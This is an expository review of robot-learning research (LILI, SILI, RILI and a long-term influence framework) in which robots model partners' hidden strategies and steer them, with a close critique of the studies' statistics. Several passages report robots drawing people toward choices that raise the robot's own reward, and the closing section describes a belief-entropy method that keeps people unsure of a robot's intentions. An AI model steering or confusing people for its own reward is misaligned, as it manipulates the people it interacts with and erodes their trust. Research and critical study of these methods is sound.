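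Leaving out a bonus also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues added an explicit reward for keeping the partner's strategy stable. In one of their tests, a LILI robot began to stabilise its partner, but its task reward fell when it did so and it did not continue. Kim and colleagues object that discounting makes LILI short-sighted. Suppose a robot must lose 1 point per round for 30 rounds, after which the partner gives in and the robot gains 1 point per round indefinitely. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted loss is about 9.6 points and the discounted gain is 0.4, so the robot should not try. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is 26 and the gain is 74, so it should. However, Kim and colleagues found that setting $\gamma$ close to 1 made LILI's training unstable.

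### Trapping a moving target

The simplest demonstration of influence is a simulated pursuit game. The robot is a point moving on a plane, and its partner is a target hidden on a circle. The robot's reward at each step is minus its distance to the target. Between rounds the target moves 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) around the circle, clockwise if the robot finished inside the circle and counterclockwise if it finished outside. The standard learner, soft actor-critic without a latent, drove to the centre of the circle in every round.

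The robot always starts from the same off-centre point, closest to the top of the circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the robot starts halfway between the centre and the top, as in the game of tag that Parekh and Losey later ran with volunteers. A target at the top is then 0.5 from the start, and a target at the bottom is 1.5 away. If the robot predicts the target perfectly but always stops just inside the circle, it makes the target move all the way round the circle about once every 31 rounds. The target's average distance from the start is then about 1.06.

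The robot can do much better by choosing where to stop. If the target is at the top and the robot stops just inside the circle, the target moves 0.2 radians clockwise, to a point 0.52 from the start. If the robot stops just outside in the next round, the target returns to the top. By alternating, the robot keeps the target within 0.52 of the start. Choosing a side loses almost no reward, since the target is on the circle and the robot has to stop beside it anyway. The robot can even bring a target from the bottom to the top in 16 rounds, with very little reward lost to the choice of stopping point. A task in which influencing the target meant giving up more reward would be a harder test.

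The trained robots behaved much as this reasoning suggests. LILAC predicted the target's position badly because it modelled the target's movements as unrelated to the robot's actions. The variant without influence found the target wherever it went, and LILI kept the target near the top. These two robots differ only in whether they count reward from later rounds, which is good evidence that the long-term objective led LILI to trap the target.

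Xie and colleagues also simulated a reaching task with two alternating targets and a driving task in which a robot car had to pass a slower one. The slower car merged into the lane the robot had last used to pass. In both tasks, the partner's strategies were equally useful to the robot, and LILI did no better than the variant without influence. Predicting the partner still helped. Without a latent, the robot in the reaching task stopped between the two targets, and the robot car kept moving into the left lane even when the other car did the same.

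### Air hockey against a robot

Xie and colleagues tested the method on real robots playing air hockey. One robot arm shot the puck to the left, middle or right, and the learning robot tried to block it. The learning robot could observe only the puck's vertical position, which did not show where the shot was going, so it had to predict the shot from earlier rounds.

The striker followed a fixed rule of aiming away from where the other robot had last blocked and never aiming at the same place twice in a row. A goalkeeper that stayed in one place could therefore block at most half the shots. Xie and colleagues also rewarded the learner with a bonus for blocking shots on the left. This gave it a reason to attract shots to that side, although the bonus did not directly reward it for doing so.

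A goalkeeper that moved at random blocked 18% of shots. Soft actor-critic without a latent blocked 44%, close to the most a stationary goalkeeper could block. With LILI, the robot blocked 91%. It could not have done this by staying in one good position, so it must have predicted most of the striker's changes of aim.

The striker spread shots evenly over the three targets against the variant that does not seek influence, according to the Stanford AI Lab. Against LILI, 41% of shots went left, and the striker mostly alternated between left and middle. This suited the goalkeeper because the rule prevented two left shots in a row, which limited the left share to 50%. LILI achieved a little under half of the possible increase from one third to 50%. Average reward rose from 1.0 to 1.15 per shot.

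The increase to 41% is clear but moderate, and about three in five shots still went to the middle or right. Stanford HAI's news article *To Cooperate Better, Robots Need To Think About Hidden Agendas* (2020) gives a stronger impression, describing a striker that continually aims where the goalkeeper is most likely to block.

This experiment also provides no evidence that LILI can learn what a partner wants. Xie and colleagues programmed the striker to change its aim according to a rule, and it had no preference for the left or the middle. The latent needed only to predict where the next shot would go, so the goalkeeper could exploit the rule without representing any reason for it.

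### Air hockey against a person

Xie and colleagues then replaced the robot striker with one human expert, who followed the same rule as the robot for choosing where to aim. The goalkeeper without a latent blocked 18 of 40 shots, or 45%. The variant of LILI that does not try to influence its opponent blocked 29 of 40, or 73%.

The difference is 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 48 if each shot is treated as independent. Shots in a sequence depend on one another, which makes the interval less reliable. The advantage is probably real for this player, but its size is uncertain, and data from one player cannot show how much results vary between people.

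The goalkeeper without a latent did about as well against the person as against the robot, whose shots it blocked 44% of the time. This is unsurprising, since it made no predictions that a person's inaccurate aim could upset. For a goalkeeper that does predict, a round in which the person intends to shoot left but hits the puck towards the middle is a poor guide to the next one. Dorsa Sadigh, one of the researchers, attributed the weaker results with a human shooter to imperfections in the person's movements, Stanford HAI reported.

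Using the striker's rule made the test easier because the person supplied the aim and timing but did not choose how to respond to being blocked. A player free to decide might shoot at the same place twice, follow no consistent pattern, or switch patterns after noticing that the robot had learned the current one. The 29 blocks are therefore evidence that LILI's predictions can withstand some human error when the latent dynamics are the ones it trained on, but not that it can discover how a particular person changes strategy.

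The result also concerns only prediction. The researchers had intended to test the full version of LILI with human opponents, but found its policy too brittle, as it worked against the robot striker but not against people. They don't explain the failure in detail, but the difference between the two versions suggests a possible cause. The full version had learned to keep the striker alternating between two targets, so it may have had less practice with other sequences. Its actions also helped only if the opponent responded as expected in the next round. A mishit shot could break that sequence, whereas the variant without influence only had to predict one shot at a time.

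Xie and colleagues had also planned a user study, but it did not take place, so their experiments did not measure LILI's influence on people. The experiments do not show whether people's strategies would follow a rule regular enough for the robot to learn, or whether the robot could then lead people towards strategies that earned it more reward. They also do not show whether people would notice the steering or object to it. People would have good reason to object in air hockey, because the robot goalkeeper gains from drawing their shots to places where it can block them.

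LILI's influence over the robot striker is weak evidence on these points because that striker could not detect a pattern in the goalkeeper's behaviour and abandon its rule. A person who realised that shots to the left earned the robot a bonus could stop aiming there, and the robot would then be planning with latent dynamics that no longer applied.

In their 2022 paper *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey still described LILI as promising for interaction between robots but not yet successful with humans. Parekh and Losey later used LILI as a baseline in a tower-building study with 11 people, where it chose the middle block 86.7% of the time. The learner without a latent had similarly kept returning to the centre of the circle.

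## Robots that learn how different people change strategy

The air hockey method, LILI, assumes that a partner always changes strategy by the same rule. Two later methods build on it. SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent) rewards the robot for getting its partner to stop changing strategy. RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent) learns many rules for how partners change strategy and infers which one the current partner is following.

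### Rewarding a robot for a stable partner

Wang and colleagues developed SILI because a robot needs a lot of data to learn a good response to every strategy its partner might use. They give the example of two beach volleyball players who both hesitate when the ball falls between them. If one always steps back, the other learns to go for the ball, and the player who steps back only has to learn to play with one kind of teammate.

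SILI keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but gives the policy the two latest predictions of the partner's strategy, $z^j$ and $z^{j-1}$. It also changes the reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, d(z^j, z^{j-1})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two predictions, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to stability. In most of their tests, Wang and colleagues had the encoder pick one of several discrete categories, so $d$ is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. They found this gave a less noisy reward than distances between continuous vectors.

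Suppose one way of acting earns the robot a task reward of −2 per step and keeps the partner steady, while another earns −1.5 but makes the partner switch. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the tests, the totals are −1 and −1.25, so the first is better. With $\beta = 0.2$, they are −1.6 and −1.4, so the second is better. In a pursuit game with three hiding places, robots earned the most task reward with $\beta$ between 0.4 and 0.8. At lower values they did not learn to stabilise the target, and at higher values they had too little incentive to reach it.

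Across seven simulated tasks, SILI earned about as much task reward as a robot given its partner's true strategy, and more than LILI. In a driving task, the other car moved to the right-hand lane if the robot had passed early on the left in the previous round, and otherwise tried to cut the robot off. Only SILI learned to avoid every collision. In another task, a speaker used a code to name one of three goals, and the code could change at any time unless the robot passed close by. SILI learned to make this detour after about 250 rounds. It then did better than a robot given the current code, because that robot still had to learn what to do under every code.

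Stabilising a partner leaves the robot no worse off in the long run if the partner settles on a strategy that is at least as good for the robot as the others. In most of the tests, all the strategies were equally good for the robot. In one exception, the target moved between two hiding places near the robot but would stay at a third one further away. SILI learned to use the distant, stable hiding place, while the other methods kept chasing the target between the near ones.

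A partner with a stable strategy is not necessarily satisfied, because the stability term does not include the partner's own reward. Wang and colleagues reported only the robot's reward. In their simulated reaching task, stability and satisfaction could plausibly go together. The partner keeps the same goal if the robot arm finishes high above the table, which the researchers compare to a robot waiter withdrawing its arm to avoid intimidating a diner. In the pursuit game, stability and satisfaction would conflict if the target were a person trying to escape, because the most stable target stays in one place, where the robot can easily catch it.

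People also like settled conventions, such as overtaking on one side, and a robot that helps establish one may help everyone. But SILI chooses the convention according to the robot's reward. The latent could stay constant whether a person keeps to one strategy because it suits them, because they have found that changing does not help, or because they have stopped paying attention to the robot. Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording people's scores or asking whether they wanted to change.

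The stability term also measures changes in the encoder's output rather than in the partner, so a robot could in principle improve its score by making its partner's changes harder to detect. Wang and colleagues tested SILI only on simulated partners and left open how a robot should stabilise a person.

### How RILI infers a rule of change

One round of data is often too little to tell whether a person is copying the robot or avoiding its choices. In the first version of RILI, Parekh and colleagues therefore gave the encoder data from the last four rounds. A single recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order, predicted the next strategy from those rounds.

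Parekh and Losey later divided this work among several networks. A strategy encoder turns the record of each round into a latent strategy. A dynamics encoder takes the last four latent strategies and returns a vector $p$ that stands for the person's rule of change. A predictor then combines $p$ with the latest strategy and the latest round to estimate the next strategy:

$$z^i = E_z(\tau^i), \qquad p = E_p(z^i, z^{i-1}, z^{i-2}, z^{i-3}), \qquad \hat z^{\,i+1} = \phi(p, z^i, \tau^i)$$

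Suppose a person playing tag hides at 0, 80, 160 and 240 degrees around a circle. The strategy encoder should capture each position, $p$ should capture the 80-degree step, and the predictor should point to 320 degrees. In practice, $z$ and $p$ are vectors of ten numbers, and they need not separate position from step so neatly.

The decoder, which reconstructs only the robot's rewards, has to reproduce those for the current round from $z^i$ and those for the next round from $\hat z^{\,i+1}$. The second error, which trains the whole chain, is

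$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = \big\lVert\, r^{i+1} - D\big(\xi^{i+1}, \hat z^{\,i+1}\big) \big\rVert$$

The dynamics encoder and the predictor each output a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single vector. Another term in the training loss keeps these distributions close to a standard normal distribution, which discourages the networks from storing more detail than is needed to reproduce the rewards. People who follow different rules can therefore share one $p$ if their rules have the same effect on those rewards.

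The dynamics encoder does not directly receive the robot's actions from earlier rounds. This could matter because a person who picks blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4 may be working along the row or may be copying a robot that picked each block one round earlier. The encoder can't distinguish these cases unless each $z$ also contains some information about what the robot did. Training can encourage the strategy encoder to include this information, since the error for the next round depends on it, and Parekh and Losey report that their simplification worked well in practice.

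The policy uses the robot's state, the predicted strategy, $p$ and the standard deviations $\sigma$ to choose an action. A large $\sigma$ means the prediction is uncertain, so the robot can learn to hedge, for example by reaching for a block in the middle. It can commit to a block at one end when $\sigma$ is small. As in LILI, the policy maximises reward over many rounds and receives no bonus for influence.

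### Simulations with hundreds of rules

Parekh and Losey compared RILI with LILI, SILI, a learner without a latent, and a robot that was told the partner's strategy. In a pursuit game, the target followed one of four rules, two of which depended on where the robot had stopped. The rule had a 1% chance of changing after each round. RILI eventually earned about as much as the robot that was told the strategy, while LILI and SILI performed closer to the learner without a latent. With one of the two reactive rules, RILI learned to stop alternately inside and outside the circle, which kept the target near the robot's starting point. LILI had learned to trap a target this way when there was only one rule, but failed when the rules varied.

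In a larger simulation, each rule moved the target around the circle by a constant step, chosen at random up to half a turn in either direction. The robot met about 300 such rules over 30,000 rounds. RILI again did almost as well as the robot that was told the position, while LILI and SILI did no better than the learner that usually drove to the centre. The researchers then froze the networks and tested them again with the first five partners for 1,000 rounds each. RILI still did well, so it had kept its ability to work with those partners while learning about the others.

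These 300 rules differ only in the size and direction of the step, so two successive hiding places are enough to calculate it. The simulation is good evidence that RILI can identify a rule within a familiar family. The robot could not influence these targets, because none of the rules depends on its behaviour. The evidence for influence comes from the simulations with only a few rules.

People are unlikely to keep to rules this simple, so Parekh and Losey asked participants in an online survey how they would evade the robot. They grouped the answers into four new rules, such as moving to the point opposite the robot. When a target started following one of these rules, every method did worse at first. During another 1,000 rounds of training, RILI's rewards again approached those of the fully informed robot, while LILI and SILI fell back to the level of the learner without a latent representation.

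At the pace of the researchers' later tower study, where 30 rounds took less than 20 minutes, 1,000 rounds could take a person up to 11 hours. Also, the online participants only described their rules, and a program then followed them perfectly.

RILI did worse when partners changed rule more often. It came close to the fully informed robot when the chance of a change was 1% or 5% per round, but not at 20%. This makes sense, because the last four strategies are a reliable guide only if one rule produced all of them and still applies. The chance that a partner keeps the same rule through three successive opportunities to change is 97% at the 1% rate but 51% at the 20% rate. In a harder task, where the partner chose a sequence of three goals out of eight, RILI also fell short even after 50,000 rounds, but it still beat the other learning methods.

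### A theoretical guarantee for new partners

Parekh and Losey also tried to limit mathematically how much worse RILI could do with new partners than with familiar ones. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let $C_{\mathcal S}$ be the robot's average cost with $N$ partners it has met, where cost is negative reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. According to the bound, its expected cost with new partners, $C_{\mathcal P}$, satisfies

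$$C_{\mathcal P}(P) \le C_{\mathcal S}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $P_0$ is the prior, a distribution over the latents $z$ and $p$ that is fixed before the robot has any data. $P$ is the posterior, the distribution that the trained robot uses, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far it has moved from the prior. Even if it has not moved at all, the square root is 0.49 for 10 partners and 0.26 for 40, at 95% confidence. These are large margins on a scale from 0 to 1.

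The underlying theorem requires that the examples be independent draws from one distribution, that the loss be bounded, and that the prior not depend on the data (Chérief-Abdellatif, Shi and colleagues, 2022, *On PAC-Bayesian reconstruction guarantees for VAEs*). For RILI, the examples are partners' rules, so the robot's new partners must come from the same population as its old ones. Parekh and Losey's proof also assumes that the robot has stopped learning, that its policy ignores $\sigma$, and that it always takes the same action in the same situation.

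The theorem does allow the posterior to depend on the data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) defines such a posterior as a function that takes the whole dataset and returns one probability distribution. RILI's posterior also depends on the sequence of rounds. Its networks return a different distribution over $z$ and $p$ for each sequence, so there is no single $P$ to put into the formula.

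In *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory*, Mbacke, Clerc and Germain address this problem for variational autoencoders, which are encoder–decoder pairs whose encoder outputs a distribution. They note that the usual bounds do not cover a posterior that changes with each input, and they prove a new theorem for that case. They do not discuss RILI, but the same objection applies to it, so its inequality does not follow from the theorem that Parekh and Losey cite.

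An encoder could memorise 1,000 training partners, producing a useful latent for each of them and a useless one for everybody else. Its average cost with the training partners would be zero. If the divergence from the prior were 20, the formula would give a maximum expected cost of 0.12 with new partners, although the true cost could be close to 1. The formula fails here because its divergence term covers only the latents, while the memorised information is in the network weights.

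Mbacke and colleagues repair the argument by proving a bound that adds up the divergences for all the training examples and includes a term for how much a small change in the networks' inputs can change their outputs. The bound also requires test data not used in training. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues instead put the probability distribution over the network weights, so that one posterior applies to every input.

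To test their bound, Parekh and Losey trained RILI with 10, 20, 30 or 40 constant-step rules, then froze each trained robot and ran it with 1,000 new rules. The cost stayed below the bound every time. This only weakly supports the proof, because the cost can easily stay below a loose bound even if the reasoning behind the bound is wrong.

The same test supports a simpler guarantee. For a predictor fixed before the test, Alquier derives a limit that needs no prior or posterior. With 1,000 independent new partners and costs between 0 and 1, the true average cost is at most

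$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.04$$

above the measured one, with 95% confidence. This guarantee is tighter and avoids the problem with the posterior, but it covers only simulated partners of the same kind. People may also change their rules because of how the robot behaves, as drivers did when they stopped yielding to a robot car. The robot's future partners would then differ from the ones it was tested on.

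### Steering people towards a hidden target

In the first test of RILI with people, Parekh and colleagues directly examined whether a robot could influence what a person did. A robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and a person stacked them into a tower. The robot earned reward for each block in the right place in a target tower, but nobody told the participants the target. If someone built from the bottom up and started with the nearest block, the robot could control which block went at the bottom by pushing that block closest to them.

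This study used a version called RILI-Transfer, which keeps its policy fixed with each new person and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It takes 10 to 80 varied movements from its training, uses the decoder to predict how much reward each would earn with this person, and carries out the one with the highest prediction. It can therefore reuse what it learned about pushing blocks while it learns how the person responds.

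Eighteen people each built 35 towers with a robot running either RILI-Transfer or SILI. The experimenters told them to build from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in. The robot had not encountered the ends-in rule in training. With all three rules, RILI-Transfer's rewards rose higher than SILI's. SILI often left the blocks at similar distances, so people stacked them in no particular order.

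The difference over the last five rounds was statistically significant, but the test had 88 degrees of freedom, which is too many for 18 people. It must have treated rounds as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The study still gives fairly good evidence that a robot can use a partner latent to influence people. But it gives no evidence that the latent captured what they wanted, because the experimenters assigned the building rules and nobody asked participants which tower they would have liked.

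### Playing tag with 22 people

Parekh and Losey then had 22 people play a computer version of tag against RILI and LILI. In each round, the person clicked on a hiding place on a circle of radius 1. The robot started halfway between the centre and the top and had ten steps to reach the person. Participants saw where it ended up before choosing their next hiding place. They could make up their own rules for where to hide and change them whenever they liked.

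In early trials, people always fled to the point opposite the robot. The researchers worried that everyone would follow the same rule, so they limited each move to a quarter of the circle. This made the game a better test of RILI, but the limit was partly responsible for the variety in people's behaviour. Without it, people might have behaved more like the partners LILI was designed for, who all react the same way.

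Both robots began with no experience and kept learning from one participant to the next, over 15,000 rounds each. Neither saw where the person was hiding, but its reward at each step was minus its distance to the person, which was enough to work out the location afterwards, as in the pursuit game. The learning algorithm could work without the person's position only because the program that calculated the reward used it.

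RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI and finished closer to them on average. A catch meant finishing within 0.5 of the person. A robot that hedges by stopping at the centre never catches anyone, because it is always a distance of 1 from the person.

The reported p-value, below 0.001, again overstates the evidence. It comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a statistic of −12.8, but with one pair of scores for each of 22 people, this statistic cannot fall below about −4.1. The test must have treated rounds, or groups of rounds, as independent. Each method also had only one continuous training run, so part of the difference could be due to chance in how the networks were initialized or in what they learned from the first few people.

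The researchers looked for influence by counting how often people hid in the upper half of the circle, which was closer to the robot's starting point. People who ignored the robot and moved at random would hide there about half the time. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI.

This is weaker evidence than the result for catches. If participants played about the same number of rounds, each played about 680 against each robot, so the last 1,000 rounds came from only about two people. The test also compared RILI with LILI rather than with the 50% expected from random play, so part of the gap could come from LILI driving people towards the lower half. If RILI did draw people upwards, it drew them to places where it could catch them more easily, even though they were trying to avoid being caught.

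### Matching a person's blocks in 30 rounds

For their second study, Parekh and Losey trained a Fetch robot arm in advance, because few people would play hundreds of rounds while a robot learns from scratch. The training used 10,000 rounds with simulated people who followed three rules. A competitive partner picked the block furthest from the robot's last choice, a collaborative partner picked the same block as the robot had, and an independent partner worked through the blocks in order. The robot then had 30 rounds to adapt to each real person.

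Eleven men took part with both RILI and LILI. In each round, the person chose one of five coloured blocks and the robot then reached for one of its own. To save time, they indicated their choices without building the towers. The robot's reward depended on how close its hand was to the block that matched the person's choice, with a bonus if the person had picked the block on their right, which was easiest for the robot to reach. The robot never observed the person's choice, so, as in tag, someone or something outside the learning algorithm had to know it to calculate the reward. A factory would also need some way to do this.

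RILI matched more blocks than LILI with 10 of the 11 people. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. This comparison is more convincing than the researchers' reported p-value of below 0.001 because it counts each person once. Their p-value comes from a test statistic of −3.93, which is more extreme than the test can produce with one pair of scores per person.

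RILI chose the middle block in 24% of rounds, and the people working with it chose that block in 22%. It chose one of the two end blocks in 39% of rounds, compared with 41% for people. These similar percentages, together with the higher number of matches, suggest that RILI was predicting people's choices rather than hedging. The percentages alone do not show that the choices matched in each round. With one participant who worked through the blocks in order, RILI made almost twice as many matches as LILI.

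The one person who did better with LILI used a different pattern with each robot. With LILI he worked through the blocks in order, a rule that both robots had been trained on. With RILI he started at the ends and moved inwards, a rule it had not been trained on. This agrees with the simulations, where RILI needed far more than 30 rounds to adjust to unfamiliar rules. Parekh and Losey acknowledge that the robot may adapt slowly to people who differ from its simulated partners.

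The experimenters also made people easier to predict by asking them to decide on a pattern, keep to it throughout and avoid choosing at random. The study therefore shows that RILI can often recognise a rule that someone is deliberately following, but not that people follow such rules when they are just trying to complete a task.

People's choices also depended on which robot they were working with. They picked the middle block in 33.6% of rounds with LILI and 22% with RILI, even though the experimenters had asked them to behave the same way with both. Two participants were copying the robot's last choice. Because LILI nearly always reached for the middle block, they chose it too, and LILI achieved its best scores with them. A latent that stood for "middle block" would have predicted these two people well only while the robot kept reaching there.

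## Drivers who stopped yielding to an influential car

In most tests of RILI, the experimenters had the partner either change rules at random or keep the same rule. People who meet the same robot many times may also change because they learn what it will do. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, using a simulated car that tried to make drivers yield. Drivers often yielded at first, but less often as they gained experience. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* reports the same studies and adds new experiments and a model of how drivers adapt.

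### A car with a fixed model of the driver

At every time step the car received the reward

$$r_R = -v_H - 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{collision}]$$

where $v_H$ is the speed of the person's car and the last term subtracts 10 points for a crash. The car therefore did best by slowing the driver down without hitting them. Participants saw a score that went up with their speed and down if they left the road or crashed. A crash cost them 100 points, ten times what it cost the car. Apart from avoiding crashes, the two objectives were opposed.

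The car chose its actions by solving a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. If $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the planned actions of the car and the driver, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their total rewards, the car computes

$$a_R^* = \arg\max_{a_R} R_R\big(a_R,\, a_H^*(a_R)\big), \qquad a_H^*(a_R) = \arg\max_{a_H} R_H(a_R, a_H)$$

On the highway, the car merged in front of the driver because the model predicted that the driver would brake rather than lose 100 points. The model treated every encounter as a new game, so it predicted the same response to the twelfth merge as to the first.

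This car had no encoder or learned partner latent. It used a hand-written reward function for the driver, and its model did not change with experience. A decline in the car's influence therefore does not by itself show that a learned latent, such as LILI's or RILI's, would fail with drivers.

### The decline over 36 encounters

Forty-five people took part online and 10 in person. Each met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. Online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. In-person participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured their lane progress, the distance they covered along the road in a fixed time.

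Between the first and last encounters, passing became significantly more common online (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). The researchers plotted the rates and reported test statistics, from which one can recover how many people switched. With a choice between two options, the statistic's size is $(a-b)/\sqrt{a+b}$, where $a$ people switched to passing and $b$ switched to yielding. Only one pair of whole numbers fits each setting:

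| Setting | Online: switched to passing (of 45) | Online: switched to yielding (of 45) | In person: rise in lane progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21 | 0 | t(9) = 2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | 20 | 2 | t(9) = 3.1, p < 0.05 |
| Roundabout | 8 | 4 | t(9) = 5.6, p < 0.001 |

The share of people who passed the car rose by 47 percentage points on the highway and 40 at the intersection. At the roundabout it rose by only 9 points, which was not significant (p = 0.248). People had rarely yielded there before, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car had little influence to lose. In person, however, the rise in lane progress was most consistent at the roundabout. Drivers who were already going first can still gain distance by entering faster or braking less.

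Better steering is unlikely to explain the change, because in-person participants had practised without the other car until they reached expert scores, and online participants did not have to steer. More plausibly, people learned how this car behaved. Online participants came to ignore its manoeuvres, while in-person participants learned to avoid them, for instance by changing lanes and passing on the other side.

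Something similar may happen on real roads. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou found that drivers cut in front of Waymo's autonomous cars at a median gap of 7.58 metres, compared with 9.57 metres for other cars. However, their data do not follow the same drivers over time.

The participants' incentives stayed the same throughout. They always earned points for speed, and the car's model included this, but they changed how they went about earning the points. A robot can therefore have a reasonable account of what a person wants and still predict their behaviour badly.

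### A formal definition of influence

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* defines influence by comparison with a baseline. Suppose that a robot starts with policy $\pi_R^0$ and the person responds with policy $\pi_H^0$. A new robot policy $\pi_R'$ is influential if

1. its expected total reward is higher than that of $\pi_R^0$, and
2. the person follows a policy other than $\pi_H^0$ when interacting with it.

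For example, a car rewarded for keeping traffic at a safe speed might first stay in the right lane while a driver speeds past on the left. If the car then moves into the left lane and the driver slows down, both conditions hold. The definition applies only when each side's reward depends on what the other does.

Neither condition includes the person's reward, so a robot that helps someone and a robot that holds them up can be equally influential. The conditions also do not require the change in the person's behaviour to cause the rise in the robot's reward. For example, if a car moves to an emptier lane, it may travel faster, and the driver who was behind it may speed up because the road ahead is clear. Both conditions then hold, although the driver's speeding up did not help the car. The researchers' informal description, in which the robot benefits because the person's behaviour shifts,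 is stricter and closer to what they test.

### A slower variable that changes the rules

The proposed remedy is to model how people's reactions change as well as the reactions themselves. It uses three equations:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$

$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

In the first equation, the person's action depends on the physical state $s$ and the latent strategy $z$, such as driving defensively. The second describes how the strategy changes in the short term in response to the robot. The rule for this change is $\phi$, for example "become defensive if the car merges in front of me". In the third, the rule itself changes, so after many merges it might become "speed up if the car tries to merge".

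The robot can observe $s$ but not $z$ or $\phi$, so the problem is a MOMDP. The robot keeps a belief over the two hidden variables and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over all encounters. That policy may give up some reward now to keep the person from adopting a rule that would make the robot lose more reward later.

In one of the researchers' simulations, the driver became aggressive if the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, and defensive again after a crash. The car could avoid provoking the driver by merging every other time, but merging every time would provoke the driver by the fourth encounter. The Stackelberg car could not account for this because its model had no memory of earlier encounters. Over 100 encounters, the car using the full framework held the driver back more, crashed less and earned more reward. It had an advantage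 because its model treated $\phi$ as a choice between the same two roles that the simulated driver switched between.

Exact solutions become impractical as the number of hidden quantities grows, so the researchers used an approximate solver that samples possible futures. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* criticises this approach as too slow for larger problems. The researchers also tested only one robot with one person, and each additional person would add another $z$ and another $\phi$.

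### Earlier methods as special cases

The researchers derive the Stackelberg method from their framework by removing $\phi$ and setting

$$z^{t+1} = \mathbf{a}_R$$

where $\mathbf{a}_R$ is the robot's whole plan. The person's latent strategy is now simply a correct prediction of what the robot will do. Since the robot knows its own plan, nothing is hidden from it, and the MOMDP reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. The person picks the best reply to the plan, and the robot picks the plan with the best reply in mind, as in the original game.

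This derivation makes the decline in influence more puzzling. If the model assumes that drivers know the car's plan, its predictions should improve as people learn to anticipate the car, yet that is when the car lost influence. People probably yielded at first because they did not know what the car would do. The model does not represent this uncertainty, so the car benefited from it by accident and could not plan to preserve it.

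The researchers derive LILI and RILI by holding the rule constant, $\phi^{t+1} = \phi^t$, and replacing the robot's probabilities with single best estimates of $z$ and $\phi$. They also use the QMDP approximation, which assumes that everything hidden will become visible at the next step. A robot that assumes this has no reason to act to learn about the person. It estimates the hidden variables and plans as if the estimates were correct.

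A constant $\phi$ describes LILI well, since LILI assumes the partner follows one unchanging rule. It describes RILI less accurately, because RILI re-estimates the partner's rule from the last four strategies and can therefore detect a change after it has happened. However, RILI has no explicit model of how its own actions might cause the rule to change.

The direct comparison between the framework and RILI used only simulated people. The tasks were chasing a target around a circle, passing another car, and reaching for the same object as a partner. Across 50 simulated people with 100 encounters each, the full framework influenced them significantly more often than RILI did in all three tasks. When a simulated person adopted a new rule, RILI had to relearn how that person behaved.

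Both robots could see the simulated person's position, which often revealed $z$ directly, so the comparison mainly tested how well they handled rule changes. A hundred encounters is also very few for RILI, which had needed about 1,000 rounds to adjust to unfamiliar rules in its own simulations. The result supports modelling rule changes, but it does not show how a well-trained RILI would do with drivers who adapt.

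### Keeping people uncertain

In their 2022 paper, before they had the full framework, Sagheb and colleagues proposed making the robot harder to predict. They tried adding random noise to its actions, rewarding it for producing movements unlike earlier ones, and rewarding it for keeping the person unsure of its aims. The last version, called belief entropy, assumes that the person holds a probability $b$ that the robot cares about coordinating with them, for example by avoiding a collision. The robot maximises

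$$\sum_t r_R^t + \lambda\, H(b^{i+1})$$

where $b^{i+1}$ is the person's belief at the next encounter, $H$ is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how much uncertainty counts. Entropy is 1 bit if the person thinks the odds are even, 0.47 if they are 90% sure that the robot will avoid them, and 0.08 if they are 99% sure. The bonus thus encourages the robot to undo what people have learned about it. The researchers acknowledge that this reverses the usual aim of making a robot's intentions clear, and that such robots may mislead people.

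The belief-entropy car slowed all five kinds of simulated driver more than the plain Stackelberg car or the noisy one did. Two of these kinds were imitations of participants recorded in the first study. The imitations could not learn, so their slower progress shows that the car's new behaviour affected them, but not that it kept anyone from adapting.

The researchers then tested the idea with a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. The drone earned reward for moving forward quickly and had to back up whenever a person insisted on going first. The Stackelberg drone always gave way when the person came within a fixed distance. The belief-entropy drone switched at random between giving way early and waiting until the person was very close. Each participant met each drone 25 times.

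The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). The t value is hard to interpret because 11 people with 25 encounters each give only 275 pairs, too few for 327 degrees of freedom, and encounters with the same person are not independent. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the Stackelberg drone, but the time it spent backing up did not increase significantly (p = 0.09). The study is therefore stronger evidence that unpredictability increased the drone's influence overall than that it kept that influence from declining over time.

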